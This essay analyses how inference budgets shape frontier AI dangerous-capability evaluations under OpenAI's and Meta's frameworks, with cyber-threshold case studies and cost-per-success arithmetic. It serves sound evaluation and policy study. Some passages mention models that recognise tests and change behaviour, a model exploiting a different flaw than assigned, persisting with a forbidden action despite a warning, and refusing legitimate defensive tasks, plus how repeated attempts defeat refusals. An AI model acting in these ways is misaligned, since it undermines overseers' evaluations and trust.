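Even the example can miss a dangerous model. If a model has a 5% chance of completing one of the attacks and can't do any of the others, it will fail all ten attempts at that attack 60% of the time. An attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the target, so 100 tries against one company are unrealistic, but a criminal group could try once against each of 100 similar companies. Ten attempts might suit an attacker with a few chances at one target, but Meta doesn't explain why it chose ten.

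The number of attempts also affects tests of safeguards. In Meta's example of a result it would accept, a model refuses or safely answers questions about biological weapons at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when users try to trick it. If a trick works on 60% of tries and each try is independent, someone who asks a question five times has a 99% chance of getting an unsafe answer. If the model instead always refuses the same 40% of questions, repeating those questions doesn't help. A refusal rate therefore needs a stated number of tries. Meta plans to report the attacks it used in its tests and to keep studying stronger ones.

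Meta's framework lists losing the ability to evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment as a catastrophic outcome, and describes two ways this could happen. The first is that new capabilities might emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. Brown's point that month-long tests can't keep up with new releases is a version of this. The second is that performance in tests might consistently fail to predict behaviour in use, which Meta connects with models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. But a model that doesn't do this could produce the same mismatch if testers stopped it after an hour and customers ran it for a month.

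### How the thresholds describe an attacker's means

A company that wants to base its test budgets on the threat has to decide who the attacker is. Both frameworks describe attackers mostly by skill. The table shows what the definitions contain.

| Threshold or scenario | Who uses the model | Cost or time in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with basic technical training | None |
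| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model itself with laboratory equipment | None |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Someone who gives only a high-level goal, or no human at all | None |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | OpenAI itself | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Meta, attack on a whole network | Attackers in general | Significantly less cost or time than without frontier AI |
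| Meta, unknown software flaws | Attackers in general | As above, for work that takes expert teams a month or more |
| Meta, known weapons of medium impact | Small groups of low or moderate skill | None |
| Meta, known weapons of high impact | A well-resourced, highly skilled group | None |
| Meta, novel biological weapons | A group with extensive resources | None |

The attacker with $10 million in Brown's example would be the wrong standard for several of these rows. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns terrorism by non-state actors, and a novice is unlikely to run thousands of agents for weeks, so a test at a few hundred or a few thousand dollars might be realistic for that threshold. A group with "extensive resources" could spend far more. If Meta used the same inference budget for its first and last weapons scenarios, at least one of the tests would be a poor match for the threat.

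OpenAI and Meta consider cost when they decide which risks to include. Both require that a harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at that scale, with that kind of attacker, or for that cost without frontier AI. OpenAI doesn't include cost in its rules for measuring capability, but Meta says it may consider monetary costs and an attacker's access to computing power. That could make tests more realistic, but it could also lead Meta to dismiss a capability because it is expensive today, even though newer models may soon make it cheap.

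Meta's scenario for unknown software flaws implies a budget. It concerns work that would take a team of human experts at least a month. Meta doesn't give the team's size, but five people working 160 hours each at METR's rate of $150 an hour would cost $120,000. If "significantly less" means a tenth of that, a model meets the cost condition when it can find and exploit such a flaw for under $12,000, including failed attempts.

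A developer can afford to test whether a success costs more than $12,000. To be 95% confident that it does, the developer would have to spend about $36,000 without a success. At the highest price AISI paid, $12,000 buys 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating from The Last Ones, as for a year-long task, suggests that 800 hours of work would take a minimum of between 0.4 and 6 billion tokens. The $12,000 would therefore probably cover at least one full attempt, and perhaps as many as 25.

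This calculation is incomplete because Meta's wording is "cost and/or time". An attacker who wants the exploit tomorrow instead of next month might pay more than the experts would cost. The budget then has no natural upper limit, and Meta would have to choose one based on who might need an exploit that quickly.

OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement are a special case because OpenAI itself supplies the inference compute. A model reaches the High level when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable research engineer as an assistant. That effect depends on how long the model may run and how many copies each researcher can use. OpenAI knows these figures and can test at the same levels. It has reportedly run thousands of agents at once on a single mathematical problem, so tests with one agent and a small inference budget would give little evidence of what its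 researchers could do with the same model.

Where attackers have to use a company's servers, the company can also limit what they spend. Meta lists strict rate limits among the safeguards it would include when retesting a model that has reached its threshold for cyber capability. If each account is limited to $1,000 of inference a month, an attacker needs 10,000 accounts to spend $10 million in a month. A result such as "harmless below $1,000" then describes what one account can do, though an attacker with many accounts can still run attempts in parallel. Rate limits also stop legitimate customers from doing long projects, and they don't help once an attacker has the model's weights.

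### What the companies promise to publish

A reader can judge a low score only if the company publishes the conditions of the test. The two frameworks also differ on publishing these conditions.

| Document | Rule for inference compute | Attacker | Numbers in the rules discussed here | Promised disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Highest settings and best available scaffolds | The adversary in each threat model, described mainly by skill | No test budget in the rules on measuring capability | Scope of testing, results and reasons for the decision |
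| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Up to the maximum context length or a plateau | State and non-state actors, described by skill and, for some weapons, by resources | Ten attempts per cyber challenge | Elicitation, time and resources spent, and evaluators' access |

Meta deserves credit for the promise in the last column. If it keeps this promise in the preparedness reports it publishes with its models, readers should be able to learn roughly what the tests cost. However, Meta could still give a vague answer, since "resources spent" could refer to staff or to the total cost of a testing programme. OpenAI could include budgets under "scope of testing" but doesn't commit to doing so.

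Four figures would be much more useful than a total: the cap on each attempt (and whether it counts the tokens an agent rereads), the number of attempts, the share of attempts that reached the cap, and the cost. The share that reached the cap is the most useful of these. If a model failed 100 attempts and stopped by itself every time, a higher cap would have changed nothing. If the cap cut off 60 of them while the model was still working, the result mostly reflects the cap.

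Both companies allow themselves to withhold details, OpenAI for reasons such as security and intellectual property, and Meta to protect trade secrets or where the law allows. There is an argument for keeping some prices secret. Criminals who read that a model can break into a company for $40,000 would learn that the attack works and how much it costs. But that argument applies to successes. If a company reports that a model failed in ten attempts at $1,000 each, attackers learn little they can use, and everyone else can judge the result.

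### Naming a threat and naming a sum

Testers often set a budget or give a reason for it, but not both. Meta sets ten attempts but doesn't explain the number. AISI explained that it capped tokens at 2.5 million to meet the needs of its time-horizon estimates, which is a good reason for a research measurement but is unrelated to what an attacker can afford. OpenAI ties its testing to an adversary but doesn't state the size of the budget.

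Irregular's cost per success comes closest to linking the test budget to an attacker's resources, because it pairs a price with a type of attacker. A framework could do the same for each threshold by naming an attacker, estimating what that attacker could spend, and testing up to that sum or until results demonstrably plateau. Meta's framework already has most of the wording needed to do this for its software scenario.

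Meta has an explicit rule about inference compute, and OpenAI's standard would require large budgets against a rich adversary, so Brown is too harsh if he means that companies' rules take no account of inference compute. He is right, though, that neither company's general rules for testing state a budget. If OpenAI's tests cost less than $100, as Brown says typical safety tests do, and its threat model includes attackers who could spend thousands, then the tests fall short of OpenAI's own standard.

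Two frameworks are a small sample, and they come from companies with unusual reasons to think about inference budgets. OpenAI sells some of the longest-running agents, and Meta has released the weights of many of its models, after which it can't limit how much computation anyone uses. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, which may handle budgets better or worse. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI notes there that the two documents overlap and that the first may go beyond what the law requires.

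Frameworks also record only what companies intend to do. A company might run very long tests despite a vague rule, or stop early to meet a launch date despite a good one. Evidence of actual practice would have to come from system cards, model by model. The closest available evidence is McFadyen and colleagues' count of sources that state no token limit, but it covers general benchmarks. A similar count of dangerous-capability tests by all the major developers would show whether Brown's "most" is accurate.

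## Three releases, and what a threshold verdict means without a budget

Three releases between December 2025 and October 2026 bear on the question of inference budgets. Google sold extra inference compute as a product. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability after tests that included 41 hours of work on a single browser. Eight weeks later, it gave the same rating to GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs about a tenth as much per token.

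### A product made of extra compute

Gemini 3 Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini 3 that uses much more inference compute on each question. Google released it to subscribers in December 2025 and upgraded it in February 2026. Critics objected that it had come out without a system card, so outsiders could not tell how Google had tested it for dangerous capabilities at the larger budget.

Brown replied that outsiders could probably have built the same thing from models that developers had already assessed. Nobody has tested this inference directly. The closest thing to a test is a result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Johan Land, an outside developer, scored 72.9% with his own scaffold around existing models. Days later, the upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6%.

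Land's scaffold came close to Deep Think but didn't match it. It failed on 27.1% of the puzzles and Deep Think on 15.4%, so Deep Think had over 40% fewer failures. The puzzles suit scaffolds because software can test a proposed rule on the examples before submitting an answer. Land's result therefore makes Brown's inference more plausible for tasks that are easy to check, but is weak evidence about other tasks. The inference also assumes that outsiders could buy access to the model inside Deep Think. If Google trained that model further before the upgrade, extra spending alone would not have reproduced the upgrade.

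Even if Brown is right, his reply mostly moves the problem to an earlier release. If anyone could build Deep Think from models that had already been assessed, those assessments should have covered what such a scaffold can do. Google had little new to report if they did, but otherwise the verdicts on those models were already incomplete, and a card for Deep Think could have corrected them, though late.

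There is also a good case for assessing the product itself. Land had to design a scaffold, get it working and pay for the model calls, while a Deep Think subscriber only had to choose an option. Some capability thresholds concern novices, and a novice can't use a capability that first requires building something like Land's scaffold. A product can give novices that capability even if it adds nothing to what an expert could already do.

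OpenAI handled a comparable case differently. In September it launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and use a time budget to decide how long to work. GPT-6 Astra already had a system card, and OpenAI added an appendix with further tests of how the agents behave over long periods.

### Forty-one hours on one browser

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that recent test results and expert assessments meant OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

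A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The September announcement reports Astra's successes and says the model needs far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its text doesn't state how many tokens, hours or dollars any success took. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives more detail.

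| Test | Astra's result | What the card's text says about the budget |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 100% | Five attempts per flaw; the lowest reasoning effort was enough |
| Internal version with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | 31.5% | Fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitGym: 869 known flaws | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 30.3% | A token cap, with no figure; no time limit |
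| SRE-Bench: 262 programs to reverse engineer | 99.2% | Four attempts each |
| Hardened browser | Working attack that escaped the browser's protections | 29 hours, then 12 more; up to 64 subagents |
| Hardened operating system | An ordinary user gained full control | Within 12 hours |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 challenges | No figure |

The browser and operating-system tests are closest to the definition. OpenAI's experts supervised the runs for safety but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and a prompt that stated the goal.

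Astra would have failed the browser test under a 24-hour limit. It succeeded at 29 hours, but not in the intended way, because experts found that the build lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI then asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. These hours are a real inference budget and more informative than a bare score, but they don't show the price, because anywhere up to 64 subagents could have been at work.

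Epoch AI's 19-day run on MirrorCode cost about $137 a day. At that rate, 41 hours would cost roughly $230 for one agent and $15,000 for a main agent with 64 subagents that never paused. Astra's actual bill could fall outside this range, because Astra is a different model and ran at a setting called Ultra. But unless the estimate is too low by a factor of several hundred, the attack cost much less than the $10 million Brown thinks a state could spend, and a criminal group could probably have afforded it.

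That is the price of one successful project, and the average price per success may be higher. The card says OpenAI's experts supervised "several" long evaluations on real targets, but it describes only two. It doesn't say whether any of the others failed, or how many times Astra tried the two it describes.

Irregular's results are less alarming. Astra found serious unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This doesn't refute OpenAI's finding, because Irregular tested without public internet access and may have used smaller budgets or harder targets. The disagreement does matter for the word "many" in OpenAI's definition. An attack on one browser and one operating system shows that Astra can beat some hardened systems, but the conclusion that it can beat "many"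 depends on OpenAI's judgment of all the evidence.

(Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming equal prices per token. Astra's tokens actually cost about twice as much, so the saving is closer to a third than to two thirds.)

### The same label at a tenth of the price

GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 27 October. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*, it costs $1 per million input tokens, $0.05 per million for input the model has recently processed, and $5 per million output tokens. OpenAI says this is a tenth of Astra's price per token. Terra is available to paying ChatGPT users and through OpenAI's API, with the protections OpenAI built for Astra.

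The report gives no cyber scores or test budget for Terra, and its other results are mixed. OpenAI says Terra matches Astra on a test of professional tasks, but still recommends Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol for hard programming tasks, where Terra solves 50.3% at its highest setting. Developing an attack on a browser is probably more like the programming tasks.

Suppose an agent processes 50 million tokens, of which 45 million are cached input, 4.5 million are new input and half a million are output. The run costs $9.25 with Terra and $92.50 with Astra, which charges ten times as much for each type of token.

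An attacker cares about the cost per success, which depends on how often each model succeeds. If Astra succeeded in half of such runs, each success would cost $185. Terra would cost less per success if it succeeded in more than 5% of them, so it could be much worse at hacking than Astra and still be cheaper to use, as long as the attacker could fail and try again. If Terra succeeded in only 1% of runs, each success would cost $925 and Astra would be cheaper, but the Critical label is consistent with all of these cases.

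Posted prices also leave out the cost of getting past the safeguards. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and in OpenAI's tests it refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal might spend more on finding a working trick and replacing banned accounts than on tokens. Someone with approved access or stolen model weights doesn't have that cost.

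Models rated Critical are also released on very different terms. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, and gave it the same rating. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that only selected, approved customers can use it at first. Three models therefore share the rating, although one is sold cheaply to the public with its cyber abilities restricted, while GPT-6 Cyber goes to vetted customers because it is meant for cyber work.

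None of this makes the label wrong. It determines which safeguards OpenAI has to apply, and a cheap model may need the same safeguards as an expensive one. But anyone who wants to know whether poorer attackers have also become dangerous needs the cost per success for each model.

### What each verdict establishes

Let c be the least that anyone would have to spend to get a model to do some dangerous task. An attacker with budget A can do it if A is at least c. Nobody knows c, and a test can only narrow it down:

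a valid success at cost b shows that c ≤ b

failure at cost b suggests that c > b

A verdict of "crossed" therefore puts an upper limit on the price of the capability, and "not crossed" puts a lower limit on it. The upper limit is firmer. Once Astra had broken into the official browser release, no later failure at any budget could show that it was unable to. But the success doesn't show who could afford to repeat it. If it had cost $10 million, it would have been evidence that a state could do the same, but not that a teenager could.

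A success can also mislead, so it must be valid to count. Astra's first browser attack worked on the wrong build. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore warns that the perfect score may be inflated. Testers can usually settle such doubts by checking the successful run.

A failure is harder to check, because the model might have succeeded with more time, more attempts or a better scaffold. This can matter a lot, as with OpenAI's verdicts on two smaller models released in September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI placed both below Critical based on automated tests, in which GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card describes no attempt by either model at the 41-hour browser project, the kind of test that contributed most to Astra's rating.

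The automated comparison also depends on the budget. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol solved up to 30.3% of the challenges and GPT-6 Sol solved 22.1%, but the older model used substantially more tokens to reach its higher score. When both had used a similar number, GPT-6 Sol was ahead. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in JavaScript engines, the two were level at similar token counts, and GPT-5.6 Sol again reached a higher score by using more (79.1% against 66.3%). GPT-6 Sol may have stopped improving, or its runs may have ended while it was still improving, in which case its maximum score is budget-censored.

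OpenAI's verdict is still probably right relative to Astra. On the recent V8 flaws, GPT-6 Sol's best success rate was 5.5%, against 31.5% for Astra, and on a set of 22 programs like those in OpenAI's own systems, it broke one and Astra broke ten. The token budget alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large. But Astra, a Critical model, might be well above the Critical threshold, so GPT-6 Sol could be weaker than Astra and still meet it.

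A later result has made one older verdict look less secure. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because in testing it could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a later comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol built working exploits for 166 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and GPT-6 Cyber built them for 948 with the same testing system. The comparison shows that "pieces of exploits" described only what one set of tests had found. It doesn't overturn the earlier verdict, because one kernel isn't "many" systems and exploiting a flaw is only part of an attack.

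### An invented threshold at several budgets

AISI's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, can illustrate how a verdict depends on the budget. Suppose a developer's threshold is a 20% chance of success, a figure invented for this example that no framework uses. Suppose also that the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget, and that all the figures refer to one task on which separate attempts are independent.

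| Total tokens | One long run | Separate runs of 2 million tokens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% | Not crossed |
| 10 million | 17% | 23% | Depends on how the tester divides the budget |
| 14 million | 20% | 30% | Crossed |
| 50 million | 30% | 72% | Crossed |

With a budget of 10 million tokens, a tester would clear the model if they used one long run but not if they used five short ones. A statement such as "below 20% at 10 million tokens" still leaves unclear whether the 20% is the chance of success for one attempt or for the whole budget. An attacker who can recognise a success will use whichever method works better.

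Price matters when the developer wants to know who can cross the threshold. At AISI's average of $10 for 50 million tokens, one dollar buys 5 million tokens and gives a 12% chance of success in one long run. If the price fell tenfold, the same dollar would buy 50 million tokens and give a 30% chance. The verdict "not crossed for one dollar" would then change from true to false, even though the model and all test results stated in tokens stayed the same.

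A developer who has recorded how many tokens a success takes can recalculate the cost of a success as soon as token prices fall, which isn't possible from a score and a verdict alone.

### Which attacker the threshold is about

The right budget also depends on the threat. In the card's account of cyber threats, OpenAI says it considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, and asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time or cost that an attack requires. It doesn't give a spending figure for either group.

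Suppose a dangerous task costs $5,000 per success with a given model, and a novice would spend at most $500 on it while a state would spend $10 million. The model is then below a threshold about novices but far above one about states. A tester who used the state's budget for both thresholds would restrict the model because of novices who can't afford to misuse it, while one who used the novice's budget would clear the model even though a state could pay for 2,000 successes. If the price fell tenfold, the novice could afford one success too.

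The tests for the two thresholds should differ in scaffolding as well as money. A test for the novice threshold should use the product as a customer receives it, perhaps with whatever scaffolds people can download, while a test for the state threshold should use the best scaffold that specialists can build. Deep Think matters more to the novice test because it let novices get by subscription what had previously required a programming project. The release may have changed very little for a state, which could already have hired someone like Land.

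Larger inference budgets can also be irrelevant to a threshold. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for novices in biology is practical laboratory skill, which it tests with questions about failed experiments. More tokens might improve the model's answers, but they wouldn't improve a novice's manual skill. For a biology threshold about novices, a trial with real novices at a modest inference budget would probably be more informative than a very long run.

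### Remedies, and what they would cost

The easiest remedy is to state the budget. AISI asks evaluators to publish token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits, so that readers can tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a short test. The Astra card gives some of this information by reporting hours and subagents. OpenAI could add the tokens, the cost and the number of attempts on each target in a few lines, without further testing.

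Most of the cost of testing at several budgets comes from the largest one. A tester can read the scores at lower budgets off the same long runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did, though with some error if the agent paces itself by the budget it has been given. OpenAI already reports success on ExploitGym as a function of output tokens, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) as a function of how many attempts the attacker makes. In the jailbreak test, the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it resists all n. OpenAI could define its capability thresholds in the same way.

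OpenAI has also varied the time that an agent believes it has. In one test of Astra, the model underlying dots, a warning forbade an action and the testers checked whether Astra persisted. It did so in 17.2% of runs with a simulated budget of four minutes and in 15.0% with a simulated year. OpenAI notes that Astra spent less simulated time on the tasks, so the lower figure may only mean that it did less. A simulated clock can't show what an agent would do after a year of actual work.

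Projections from cheap runs are more useful for warning that a model may reach a threshold than for ruling it out. If a curve is heading for the threshold, the developer has a reason to pay for a longer run or add safeguards early. If the curve looks flat, the model may still succeed later or on a different scaffold. Projections also produce false alarms, as a straight line would have done for GPT-5.5 on the NanoGPT speedrun. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads the developer to pay for another long run, but it does more if it leads straight to a ban on release.

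Safety margins avoid the need for a forecast, but their size can decide the verdict. In the Astra card's biology testing, for example, Astra often refuses dangerous questions, so OpenAI counts each refusal as correct to get a conservative upper bound. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the indicative threshold of 80%. The adjustment is sensible because a refusal, like a run that hits its token cap, doesn't show that the model lacks the answer.

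A margin for a larger budget would be much cruder. In the invented example, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about 18 points, so a developer who tested at 2 million tokens but wanted to cover attackers with 20 million would have to lower the trigger from 20% to about 2%. On a small test, a single lucky success would then be enough to reach it. It would be better for a score that low to prompt a longer test than to count as proof of danger.

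Re-testing after release deals with changes in prices, scaffolds and products built on the model, as long as the developer can still restrict access. To limit the cost, a developer could repeat only the tasks the model had failed, and only after a change of a stated size, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of a run.

These measures directly require far fewer resources than OpenAI devoted to safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and left many of Astra's training and testing jobs suspended until they met new security rules. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Long tests needn't add much delay either. The browser project took 41 hours, while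 25 days passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its verdict.

False alarms are the more serious objection, because restrictions also affect defenders. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitoring may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks, so the heaviest users of inference compute may be affected most. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on the RemoteExploitBench benchmark, while Astra refused all of them, even with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme of wider access for defenders. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 serious flaws in Firefox that nobody had reported, and Mozilla has fixed many of them. If OpenAI had wrongly kept such a model from Mozilla, the flaws would have stayed open for longer. Vetted access reduces this harm but doesn't remove it, since small companies and volunteers may never pass the vetting.

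Another objection is that developers don't wait for a threshold verdict anyway. OpenAI began restricting work on Astra on 7 August, when it could say only that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. In December 2025, it had said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cyber capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company linked the growing risk to models that could work on their own for longer. Anthropic also applied stricter protections to Opus 4 in 2025 before establishing that the model needed them.

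This is a strong objection to the claim that a budget-censored score leads directly to an unsafe release, because a developer that acts on "cannot rule out" has already allowed for some error in its tests. But the developer still needs a reason to take the precaution. For Astra, the reason was a set of strong results, and a model that scores poorly because its runs were too short doesn't provide one. Treating every model as Critical is also impractical if it means pausing training and paying for a fifth more compute, so a developer has to choose which models to treat that way. OpenAI made that choice for GPT-6 Sol and Luna based on automated tests.
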